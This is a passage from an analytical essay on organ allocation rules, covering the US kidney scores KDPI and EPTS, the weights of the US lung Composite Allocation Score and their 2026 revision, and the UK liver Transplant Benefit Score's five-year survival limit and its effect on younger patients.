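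At a second forum, in St Louis in January 2009, participants suggested matching patients to donors by age, which would be simple. Only months earlier, the committee had rejected matching by age alone, because it ignores illnesses such as diabetes and because donors tend to be younger than patients. The committee now returned to the idea, and the plan it published in February 2011 gave the best 20 percent of kidneys first to the patients with the longest expected survival and offered the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. American Medical News (2011) reported a forecast that the average recipient would gain 5.4 years of life over dialysis, up from 4.9.

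The federal government then objected that the plan broke the Age Discrimination Act by using age so explicitly in a federally funded program, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), which reports a seminar by Robinson. For a kidney from a 34-year-old donor, for example, a 49-year-old patient would have come ahead of a healthier 50-year-old because of the one-year difference in age. According to the OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), the committee consulted legal experts and dropped the age bands because people might perceive them as discrimination.

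The committee kept the other half of the plan. The best fifth of kidneys would go first to the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival, and expected survival would not affect how patients were ranked for the remaining kidneys. Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, showed the board how much the committee had changed its plan.

| Design | Forecast gain in life years | Kidneys going to patients over 50 |
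|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The adopted rule gave up about two-thirds of the gain forecast for LYFT to keep older patients' chances roughly unchanged. All these gains may look larger than they are. The 15,223 figure counts all years lived after transplant, including those that recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway. The 2011 forecast amounts to an extra half year for each of roughly 10,000 recipients, or about 5,000 years in total. If the other rows use the same measure, the gain given up was also smaller than the table implies.

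### Calculating the two scores

The rule uses one score for kidneys and another for patients. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) ranks a donor's kidneys by estimated risk of failure against those recovered in the previous year. A kidney with a KDPI of 90 percent has a higher estimated risk than 90 percent of those kidneys. The formula uses the donor's age, height, weight, creatinine, history of high blood pressure and diabetes, cause of death, and whether the donor was declared dead after their heart stopped. The OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024) estimates that 80 percent of kidneys with a KDPI of 20 percent still work after five years, compared with 61 percent of those with a KDPI of 90 percent.

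The patient's score is called Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS). Its name is slightly misleading, because a low EPTS predicts a long life. The formula in the OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) has the same coefficients as the 2012 proposal:

```
Raw EPTS = 0.047 × (age − 25)
         + 0.398 if the patient has had an organ transplant
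         + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)
         + 0.130 if not on dialysis

If the patient has diabetes, also add:
           1.262
         − 0.015 × (age − 25)
         − 0.237 if the patient has had an organ transplant
         − 0.099 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)
         − 0.348 if not on dialysis
```

The age terms are zero for anyone under 25. Suppose patient A, whose position is much like Grawe's at Dallas, is 54 and not yet on dialysis, with no diabetes and no earlier transplant. Patient B is 40, has diabetes and has spent four years on dialysis.

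| Term | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.047 × 29 = 1.363 | 0.047 × 15 = 0.705 |
| Years on dialysis | 0 | 0.315 × ln 5 = 0.507 |
| Not on dialysis | 0.130 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 |
| Diabetes combined with age | 0 | −0.015 × 15 = −0.225 |
| Diabetes combined with dialysis | 0 | −0.099 × ln 5 = −0.159 |
| Raw EPTS | 1.493 | 2.090 |

The OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025) converts the raw value into a percentage by comparing it with everyone on the list. A scores 20 percent and B 43 percent, so A gets priority for the best kidneys and B, who is 14 years younger, does not. Without diabetes, B would have scored 14 percent. The raw values come from a regression on the survival of past recipients, and the difference between them means that B's estimated risk of dying at any given time after a transplant is about 1.8 times A's.

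A is barely within the limit and, if nothing else changed, would lose his priority about seven months after his 54th birthday. Oddly, starting dialysis would at first improve his score to 17 percent, because the 0.130 disappears before the dialysis term grows.

The formula also sets an age limit that the rule doesn't state. Nobody aged 58 or over can score 20 percent or less on the 2025 table, however healthy they are. Friedewald's slides showed a similar pattern before the board voted: 97 percent of candidates aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth, and essentially none of the nearly 46,000 who were over 55. The committee could fairly answer that age now counted through its measured effect on survival, alongside three other facts, and only for a fifth of kidneys, but for patients of 60 the compromise is as absolute a limit as the age bands were.

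Neither score predicts especially well. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which is 0.5 for a model that does no better than chance at telling who will live longer and 1.0 for a perfect one. EPTS reaches 0.69 and KDPI about 0.60, while the OPTN's 2012 proposal put MELD at 0.87. The committee had asked for only four patient factors to keep EPTS simple and transparent. This reduced accuracy only slightly, since a model with every available factor reached only about 0.72. EPTS is much better at separating a healthy 25-year-old from a diabetic 65-year-old than at separating patients on either side of the 20 percent cutoff, where the rule uses it.

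### What else changed in 2014 and afterwards

Most of the public argument was about age, but two less contested changes probably mattered as much to many patients. First, a patient's waiting time now counts from the day dialysis begins, even if a hospital registers the patient years later. Patients who register before they need dialysis can still begin accruing time earlier, once their kidney function is low enough. Robinson showed the panel a chart in which transplant rates for listed patients of different races converged after 2014, and he connects this with the change in waiting time. The connection is plausible, though several other parts of the rule changed at the same time. Some of the effect may also have been temporary, because patients with many years of uncounted dialysis moved up the list all at once.

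The other change was for sensitised patients, those with a high CPRA. In 2010 a patient with a CPRA of zero received about 17 compatible offers a year, while a patient with a CPRA of 100 percent received 0.09, or one every eleven years. The old rule was too crude because it gave the same four points to everyone at 80 percent or above. Patients at 80 to 84 percent received 534 transplants per 1,000 patient-years, more than twice the rate of patients without antibodies, while those at 100 percent received 24.

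The new scale starts at 0.08 points for a CPRA of 20 percent and rises to 202.10 at 100 percent. A year of waiting earns one point, so the maximum equals about 202 years of waiting. Patients at 100 percent also gained priority for compatible kidneys from anywhere in the country. An OPO sets aside this kind of priority when it skips a patient such as Marcus Edsall-Parr.

Later revisions have not changed the compromise over age. The OPTN has replaced the old local territories with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital, and in October 2024 it removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the KDPI. It updates the reference tables every year. A larger change has been under discussion for some time. The OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* describes a single composite score that would remove hard boundaries between groups of patients.

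### Robinson's account

Robinson groups the methods people recommend for governing important algorithms into participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing, and finds all four in the kidney story. People participated through the hearings, forums and comment periods. He uses "transparency" to mean more than publishing the formula. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he says that people outside the profession could join in only because experts had worked to produce plain summaries and charts. Forecasting let them see the consequences of a plan before anyone adopted it, as with the chart at Dallas. The SRTR is responsible for auditing.

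The forecasts seem to have done the most to make participation effective. Grawe could object to a fall in transplants for people his age only because someone had calculated it, and a patient would have had little hope of working out that effect alone from the LYFT formula, which had 17 inputs. Whoever makes the forecasts therefore has a good deal of power. Robinson recognises this risk but prefers one well-funded central analysis, with the data open for others to check, because most of the people affected could never afford their own.

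He also found that the meetings changed what people thought was fair, though he had expected them only to collect existing opinions. This is encouraging if people learned from one another, but it also makes the final agreement harder to interpret, because those who stayed for ten years may have come to see the problem as the committee did.

Robinson calls numbers a "moral anesthetic" because they let officials say that one patient had more points than another and avoid saying that they chose who would go without. He thinks this can be useful as well as dangerous, since somebody has to choose. He also worries that a long debate about a formula draws attention away from the rest of the transplant system. Hospitals, for instance, have reason not to list patients who might lower their survival figures. At a meeting Robinson attended, one surgeon said, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a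 97% world".

### Did participation make the rule acceptable?

Participation clearly changed the rule. As Robinson points out, the experts wanted to maximise life years and got something very different. Objections from older patients caused much of this change between 2007 and 2008, when the committee added dialysis time to the score. After that, other people's arguments were decisive. The OPTN attributes the end of LYFT to its complexity, which was mainly a problem for hospitals. It attributes the end of age matching, which forum participants had suggested, to legal advice.

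Formal comments on the finished proposal came after the important choices had been made in earlier rounds, and they had much less effect. Friedewald's slides list 16 comments on EPTS, some about its accuracy and its use of age, but the committee left it unchanged. The comments that changed the text dealt with details such as consent forms for high-risk kidneys and blood tests for certain matches.

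The people who took part were not a representative sample of those affected. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patient group for his disease, and another activist heard about the process because his kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. Participants had to be able to fly to a hotel and give up the day, which is hard for someone on dialysis. The OPTN names seven organisations at the St Louis forum, four of which represented professionals. Patients whom no hospital had put on the waiting list had the most to gain from a different system and were the least likely to know about the meetings.

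Eight comments and two of the OPTN's regions opposed the new waiting clock's credit for dialysis before registration, and one committee member wanted to cap it. The kidney committee kept the credit without a cap because its data showed that capping or removing it would hurt minority candidates most. The OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee had strongly supported the credit. If the kidney committee had simply followed the comments it received, the rule might have been less fair. Robinson raises a similar problem with livers, where in surveys the public would put former alcoholics lower on the list even when those patients would do better after a transplant.

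It is much harder to show that participation made people accept the result. Robinson says many of the experts are still angry that the system does not maximise benefit. The compromise has lasted more than a decade, which is some evidence of acceptance, but patients who dislike it can't take their place on the list elsewhere. Some officials may not have taken the process seriously. In an email released during a congressional inquiry, a UNOS executive who was chief executive by the time of the panel compared public participation to hanging a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall. Robinson finds the comparison troubling, but thinks the outcome in the kidney case shows that it was wrong there.

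## Value judgements in the weights of the US lung score

The kidney committee spent ten years deciding how much expected survival should count against waiting time and age. The US lung rule settles many such questions in a single sum, the Composite Allocation Score (CAS), which has set the order of the match run for lungs since March 2023. Its published weights show how much urgency it takes to outweigh another patient's youth or a long flight for the donor lungs. The trade-offs are therefore easier to find and dispute than in older rules.

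The previous lung rule sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's exact blood type at hospitals within 250 nautical miles, and ranked them by a medical score only within each group. A dying patient at 251 miles could rank below a fairly stable one at 249. The OPTN (2021) board paper on the new score proposed removing these hard boundaries, starting with lungs.

### How the score adds up

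Each part of the score has a weight, which is the most points it can give, and a rating scale, which turns a fact about the patient into a share of those points. According to the OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, the shapes of these scales come from "data analysis or value judgements". The table uses the weights from March 2023.

| Part | Points | What someone measures or estimates | What the OPTN chose |
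|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | Days the patient would live in the next year without a transplant | To look one year ahead and give most of the points to the sickest |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | Days the patient would live in the five years after a transplant | To look five years ahead and count every day equally |
| Candidate biology | 15 | Share of donors ruled out by blood type, antibodies and height | To give each 5 points, and how steeply the points rise |
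| Patient access | 25 | Whether the patient joined the list before turning 18 (20 points) or has ever donated an organ (5 points) | That either should count at all |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | Distance from the donor's hospital to the patient's | How fast the points fall with distance |

The survival estimates come from regression models that use facts such as the patient's age, diagnosis and six-minute walking distance. The estimates can be wrong, and better data could improve them. Data can also show who would gain from each choice in the last column, but people still have to decide which choice to make.

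The two survival parts show how much a rating scale can matter:

```
Urgency points  = 25 × (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24
Survival points = 25 × days / 1826
```

Losing 100 days of expected survival over the coming year adds 1.5 urgency points for a patient who was expected to live the whole year, but 15.3 for one who was expected to live only 100 days. The OPTN chose a curve because the sickest patients may not live to receive another offer. That is a good reason for a curve, but it doesn't determine how steep the curve should be.

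The two survival parts have equal weights, but the curve makes a day on the waiting list worth more points the less time a patient has left. Losing one more day before transplant is worth as many points as about 13 extra days of life after it for a patient with 30 days left, but less than one extra day for a patient with 350. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* gives the formula for the earlier Lung Allocation Score, which counted a day of survival on the waiting list twice as heavily as a day after transplant for every patient. Day for day, the OPTN has therefore increased the emphasis on urgency for anyone with less than about eight months to live, although comparing only the weights would suggest that it had halved it.

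The patient access points have the least medical basis. Patients get 20 points if they register before their 18th birthday, but none if they register on it. As a result, a 17-year-old who would almost certainly survive the year without a transplant ranks level with an otherwise identical adult who has 24 days left. The guide also describes a hypothetical 69-year-old who once donated an organ and would be expected to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant. At the 2023 weights, he gets 3.4 points for medical urgency and 5 for his past donation. One can defend this because he took a risk for someone else and transplantation depends on people like him, but neither reason concerns the state of his lungs.

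### The correction for blood type O

The biology points compensate patients who can accept lungs from few donors. Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, but patients of any blood type can accept type O lungs. The new score dropped the old rule's priority for patients with the donor's exact blood type, which had helped type O patients get type O lungs.

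Transplant rates for type O patients then fell significantly. Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, said in a public comment on the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the fall was unanticipated because the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping the old priority.

The difficulty came partly from the scale of the curve that the score uses for antibodies and height, which gives very few points to anyone who can still accept a fair number of donors. On that curve, a patient who can't use half of all donors would get 0.45 of a possible 5 points. In September 2023 the OPTN rescaled the points for blood type so that type O gets the full 5, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. This gave type O patients more points even though the share of donors they could use had not changed.

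Sinha says the correction improved transplant rates for type O. In *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), Krynychka and Hartwig still list type O patients among those at a disadvantage, although they find the score seems to have improved access for women and short patients. The lung committee had prepared another plan to help type O patients, but the board told it to deal with allocation out of sequence (AOOS) first.

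### Asking people for the weights

The simplest way to set weights is for a committee to choose them, but the OPTN's lung committee wanted more support for its weights. In an early paper, the OPTN said it would combine several methods and invited the public to take part. One method is the analytic hierarchy process, a ranking exercise open to anyone. Participants see pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which matters more if all else is equal.

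Whether distance matters more than blood type depends on how great the distance is. Few people would let 50 miles outweigh a patient's difficulty in finding a donor, but many might let 2,000 miles do so. Two participants with the same values could therefore give opposite answers to this question if they had different distances in mind.

The OPTN also used revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from the choices people make. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of this analysis produced weights of 15 percent for biology and 20 percent for patient access, though patient access has 25 percent in the final score. Before choosing weights for urgency, post-transplant survival and placement efficiency, the committee asked for forecasts of the consequences of different weights. The forecasts let the committee see what it would be trading, but it still had to judge how many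 deaths a shorter flight is worth.

Computer scientists have developed more formal ways of inferring weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) studied kidney exchange, in which patients with a willing but incompatible living donor swap donors. The researchers asked 100 people online which facts about patients an allocation policy morally ought to consider. The most common answers were age, health habits such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 pairs. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness was chosen in 94 percent of comparisons, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission was chosen in 6 percent.

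The team fitted a model in which the chance of choosing patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. The favourite patient scored 1.00 and the runner-up, who differed only in having had skin cancer, scored 0.24. The scores measure how reliably people agree, so a slight preference shared by almost everyone produces a large gap, and these results don't mean that people thought the first patient's life was worth four times as much. The team also never asked people whether, say, two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so it used the scores only to choose between plans that gave the largest possible number of transplants.

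In five-year simulations, the standard algorithm matched about 62 percent of each kind of patient. With the scores as a tie-breaker, the most favoured kind got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured, and almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results hardly changed. This is reassuring for a tie-breaker, but it doesn't carry over to the lung score, which adds up its weights for every patient, so their sizes matter as well as their order.

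Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to asking people about patients or attributes at all. They think this confuses means with ends, and that people should say what they want the system to achieve while a computer works out which rule achieves it. They showed participants pairs of yearly results for an entire heart allocation system. In one pair, the second option had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants, and 55 fewer among people from disadvantaged communities.

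The 26 people who finished all came from academic communities. Each made about 40 such comparisons, and an algorithm inferred how much weight each person gave to six goals.

On average, participants gave 0.37 of the weight to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, 0.12 to the overall transplant rate, 0.10 to patients who are biologically hard to match, 0.09 to patients from disadvantaged communities and 0.04 to distance. In ten further comparisons, the inferred weights predicted a participant's answer 76 percent of the time. The team then trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the average weights and tested it on records from 2019. The network achieved 95 percent of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current US rule.

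A simple rule that gave each heart to whoever would gain the most years of life already reached 92 percent, so the other five weights contributed little to the improvement. People also disagreed a good deal about the weights, which the average does not show. The weight on biological disadvantage had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few people cared about it a lot and most hardly at all. Anyone can read the six weights, but a patient could no longer work out their own priority by hand, because a neural network would turn the weights into a ranking.

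### The change of May 2026

The OPTN's board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 points, hoping that OPOs would follow the match run more closely if fewer distant hospitals appeared near the top. The change took effect in May 2026, against the advice of the board's lung committee. To make room, the OPTN multiplied every other weight by 85/90. Urgency, post-transplant survival and patient access each fell from 25 points to 23.61, and biology fell from 15 to 14.17.

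This can reverse the ranking of two hypothetical patients, one of whom is far from the donor but has more points for everything else.

| | Distant patient | Near patient |
|---|---|---|
| Other points, at the 2023 weights | 42 | 34 |
| Share of the distance points | 20% | 95% |
| Score before the change | 42 + 2.0 = 44.0 | 34 + 9.5 = 43.5 |
| Score after the change | 39.7 + 3.0 = 42.7 | 32.1 + 14.3 = 46.4 |

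The near patient now gets the first offer, although nothing about either patient has changed. This example holds the distance scale fixed, but the OPTN also replaced the scale when it raised the weight. According to the formulas in the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), points fell slowly with distance on the old scale. A patient 40 nautical miles from the donor got 9.99 points and a patient 800 miles away got 7.69, a gap of 2.3. The new scale falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles, so the same two patients get 14.76 and 6.75, a gap of 8.0. With the higher weight and the old scale, the gap would have been only 3.5.

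Suppose two patients differ only in their distance from the donor and the number of days they are expected to live over the next year. The nearer patient is 40 miles away and expected to live 200 days. Before the change, the other patient, 800 miles away, ranked first if expected to live about 153 days or fewer. The threshold is now about 79 days.

When the weight on efficiency rose from 10 to 15 percent, medical urgency lost 1.39 points and the other parts of the score lost the rest. Even specialists have misdescribed this: Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct lung transplantation at Tampa General Hospital, wrote that all five points came from urgency. Someone who knew only about the new weight would underestimate the change for distant patients, because most of it is in the new scale.

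### What the simulations predict

In November 2025, the OPTN lung committee compared three new distance scales, each at several weights (OPTN, 2025). The simulation predicted that lungs would travel about 100 nautical miles less under the version the board later adopted. The median number of hospitals with a patient in the first 25 places on the match run would fall from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list would rise slightly, but within the simulation's margin of error. Under another scale, which gave full points to everyone within 100 miles, deaths would rise more clearly, even at the old weight of 10 percent.

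Transplant rates for type O patients hardly changed in the simulation, perhaps because they are a large share of all patients. Rates for children fell slightly under all three scales, but least under the adopted one. The shortest patients already had the lowest transplant rates, and these might fall a little further. A representative of the SRTR pointed out that short patients are disproportionately women, and that the disadvantages of being short and having type O blood multiply in patients with both.

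These effects are small, but the simulation may not capture all of them. The SRTR's representative warned that patients who wait longer may survive to surgery but arrive in much worse condition, so the death rate alone would understate the harm. An HRSA representative noted that some of the predictions were speculative because the data came from 2024, when OPOs placed about 15 percent of lungs out of sequence.

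A study in the journal *CHEST* found larger effects on the ranking. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports that Valapour, Jarrod Dalton and colleagues analysed 3,917 adult patients at 61 transplant centres. They estimated how many compatible donors were available to each patient, giving less weight to distant donors, as the score does. Even under the 2023 weights, centres in the West had about 30 percent fewer donors by this measure than centres in the Midwest. The new weights reduced the donor count in every region and widened the differences between regions. When the team re-ranked patients, 23.9 percent of those in the top ten dropped out of it, and patients with type O blood were among those who lost the most priority.

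A measure that discounts distant donors will fall in every region if the discount gets steeper. But the number of lungs stays the same, and each patient who drops out of the top ten makes room for another, so the fall is less serious than it sounds. The wider gap between regions is more worrying, because patients in the West have fewer nearby donors to make up for the ones they lose. The result for type O patients doesn't necessarily contradict the committee's simulation, because a patient can lose places on many match runs and still get a transplant, perhaps after a longer wait.

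### Is the extra weight on distance worth it?

Lungs survive only a few hours outside the body, so long flights raise the risk of damage as well as the cost. The 2023 score made long flights more common. Before it took effect, a simulation cited in an OPTN briefing paper predicted that the median distance between donor and recipient would rise from 195 to 353 nautical miles. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* lists shorter preservation times, less travel for surgical teams and lower costs among the benefits of keeping organs close, but warns that geographical limits can also hurt patients who already struggle to get care.

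Supporters of the change also argue that the points for blood type or height protect nobody if an OPO abandons the list. HRSA told the committee that AOOS had affected about 90 percent of patients on the waiting list. It added that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation the most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. One would expect this pattern if the score had made the list harder to follow. The committee's vice chair explained that an OPO facing a long list with many hospitals may choose to place the organ quickly instead of following the list. LifeLink of Florida, an OPO, commented in favour of removing unnecessary barriers to placing organs and reducing avoidable waste. The new scale also has no absolute boundary, so very urgent patients and children can still receive lungs from far away.

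Opponents mostly accept that distance should count, but they doubt that giving it more weight will make OPOs follow the list. One committee member pointed out that a hospital gets 30 minutes for each of its patients, even when several are on the same list. Working through the first 20 places could therefore take at least 11 hours however close the hospitals are, and having 14 hospitals near the top instead of 16 would do little to shorten that. Members also noted that compliance had already improved in the previous two months without any change to the score. The SRTR's representative thought the new weights could even increase AOOS, if hospitals tried to make up for the access their short and type O patients had lost.

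Elgharably and Chandrashekaran observe that hospitals that don't want to fly far can already set their filters to refuse distant offers. The two fear that the change will hurt older patients with fibrotic lung disease, who already score poorly on five-year survival and may need lungs from a wider area. The 2023 weights also appear to have been helping the sickest patients. HealthDay's *Use of Composite Allocation Score for Lung Transplant Wait List Improves Outcomes* (2025) describes a registry study by Mary Raddawi and colleagues that found substantially better waiting-list outcomes in the score's first year than in earlier periods, although other things also changed over those years.

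Sinha would prefer to address the logistics directly, for instance by predicting which hospitals will accept an organ and building that into the match run. If efficiency must have 15 percent, he would take all five points from the 20 that children receive, since he thinks 15 would still put them ahead of any adult. In fact, an adult with only days to live could outscore a child who is in little danger. His proposal shows that cutting the other parts by the same proportion was not a neutral choice, because it kept the old balance among them, which was itself a set of value judgements.

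There is a strong case for giving distance some weight, but a much weaker one for raising that weight to 15 percent to reduce AOOS. Unlike most disputes about weights, whether the change makes OPOs follow the list is a factual question, and the OPTN planned to track it with monthly data. Its plan treats August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period of heightened attention to AOOS. This should help avoid crediting the new weights with an improvement that began earlier, but it can't show how much compliance would have improved without the change.

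## Value judgements in what the UK liver score predicts

The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) ranks liver patients by a single prediction, the extra survival each could expect from the liver on offer, which NHSBT's statisticians calculate from the records of past patients. Unlike the US lung score, it has no weights chosen by a committee. But someone had to decide how many years of survival to count, so the score is not the purely medical calculation it appears to be. That decision put young adults at a disadvantage that NHSBT has been slow to correct.

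### How the score works

An NHSBT working group began comparing possible rules in November 2013. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group wanted the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. Patients could be ranked by need, which puts the sickest first, by utility, which favours those who would live longest after a transplant, or by benefit, which is utility minus need. The group recommended benefit in November 2014. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life.

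The scheme started on 20 March 2018 and covers only livers from brain-dead donors, about half of the total. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. Some patients, including those whose liver has suddenly failed, get priority over everyone with a score.

For most other livers, the computer first picks one of two lists at random. One liver in ten goes to patients with "variant syndromes", conditions such as intractable itching that the scheme treats as less urgent, and the computer ranks these patients by waiting time. For the other nine, it leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and calculates a TBS for everyone who remains:

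```
Need    = expected days alive in the next 5 years without a transplant
Utility = expected days alive in the next 5 years with this liver
TBS     = utility − need
```

Need and utility come from separate regression models. Each model starts from a baseline curve of the share of patients still alive after each day, and raises or lowers it according to the patient's characteristics. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to the *Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, explains that at launch the calculation used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of disease and the five blood tests in MELD 3.0. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes, so a patient's score changes with every liver.

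The score counts days of survival, but the British Liver Trust, a charity, tells patients that it compares their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. This description is easier to follow but not quite right. If one patient would die after four weeks without a transplant and another after four years, neither would be alive at five years, but the score gives the first patient much more priority.

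### What the five-year limit leaves out

Suppose two patients could take the same liver, and that their doctors somehow knew exactly how long each would live.

| | Patient aged 28 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 6 months |
| Survival with this liver | 35 years | 12 years |
| Full gain | 32 years | 11.5 years |
| Survival with this liver, up to the limit | 5 years | 5 years |
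| Gain that counts | 2 years | 4.5 years |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as much, but the older one gets the offer. The limit leaves out 30 of the younger patient's 32 years. It would also shrink Baker's lead over Adams, in the example at the start, from ten years to one month.

A somewhat longer limit might not help. With a ten-year limit, the 62-year-old would still be ahead by two and a half years, and the order would change only with a limit above 14.5 years. Real survival times vary, so some of a young patient's advantage would count even under a shorter limit. But predictions over such long periods have to rely on data from people who had transplants many years ago, when surgery and drugs were different.

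The developers said they chose five years because data for this period were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes this explanation. It also quotes a patient group that told officials in 2015, three years before the launch, that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group added that long waits damage young people's careers and family lives. The US kidney committee had faced the same choice with LYFT and decided against a cut-off.

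A limit can be defended as fair, because without one young patients would outrank most older ones, including some who would die within weeks. Under a five-year limit, the next five years of life count equally for everyone and later years don't count, which many people of 62 might think reasonable. But fairness wasn't the developers' reason for choosing the limit, and the limit fits badly with the scheme's stated purpose, since NHSBT said it expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers.

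### Longer waits for younger patients

In August 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. According to Personnel Today, the gap had been about 40 days under the old system, and patients aged 26 to 39 had waited 172 days on average. Whether the longer wait is unfair depends partly on whether the younger patients were in less danger, because patients in less danger can wait more safely.

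A 2024 study by the team behind the *Lancet* letter examined this using the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002 and who were ill enough to join the list. The team filled in the other characteristics with representative synthetic data, then calculated what the TBS models would predict for each patient.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
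|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is a British score for the severity of liver disease based, like MELD, on blood tests. The older and younger groups were equally ill by UKELD and by two versions of MELD, but the older group's median TBS was almost twice as high. Some older patients could reach a TBS likely to bring an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

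Nearly all of the gap comes from the need model. Both groups were predicted to live for most of the five years (1,826 days) after a transplant, so their predicted utilities are nearly the same. Narayanan and colleagues make the same point about the whole scheme. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so almost everyone's utility is close to four and a half years, and the ranking depends mostly on need. NHSBT had introduced the score largely to take survival after transplant into account.

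Older patients may still die sooner, as the need model predicts. UKELD and MELD don't include age, so two patients with the same blood results can face different risks. The scheme's defenders say the risk is higher for older patients. According to the 2024 study itself, livers moved from younger to older patients after 2018, and death rates on the list became equal across the age range. If older patients had previously been dying more often, some of this shift corrected an injustice to them.

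The team doubts that the predictions are as accurate as they look, partly because the waiting-list data are biased. Once a patient has had a transplant, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it, so the model has to estimate this from people who were still waiting. A better estimate of need would settle part of the dispute over age, but the limit would still leave out the same decades.

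Long waits also harm patients who survive them. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response that seven patient charities sent to NHSBT in April 2025, includes accounts from people who had waited a long time. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, waited over three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned to end their life if their condition got any worse. Both survived, so a rule that measures need by the risk of death would count their waits as a success.

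### Sarah Meredith and the calculator

A Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues describe, brought the dispute to a wider public in November 2023. The investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors didn't know even the basics about it, and when she asked the NHS for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

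NHSBT had not tried to keep the score secret. In 2018 PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* told people on the waiting list to expect a letter about the scheme, and named age among the factors. But patients could not learn from such a letter how much their own age would count.

Meredith eventually learned this from a web calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had co-written the *Lancet* letter. She could see how someone like her scored without understanding the regression behind the score. She could do little with the result, because her doctors could not override the score and she could not appeal against it. The UK's appeals panel considers only whether patients who fall outside the criteria may join the list.

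Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that for anyone under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough" for priority. NHSBT denied that nobody under 40 could come first. Over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because the score ranked each of them as the patient who would benefit most, and 285 more had received one by other routes.

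NHSBT's figures refute the claim that young adults cannot get a liver through the main list, but they don't show that young adults had a fair chance. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 2,389 transplants through the main list in seven and a half years, so young adults received about 14 percent of them if those three years were typical. Whether that is too few depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were. It is more telling that over two-thirds of the young adults' livers came by other routes. One such route is for each centre to assign some livers itself. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement of September 2025, calls these livers a "lifeline" for some patients because doctors can use them to make up for a low score.

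### Why cancer raised predicted survival

The score also disadvantaged patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a common liver cancer, in its first three years. Excluding the months when Covid suspended the scheme, these patients rarely received livers through the TBS. Attia and colleagues report that they were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

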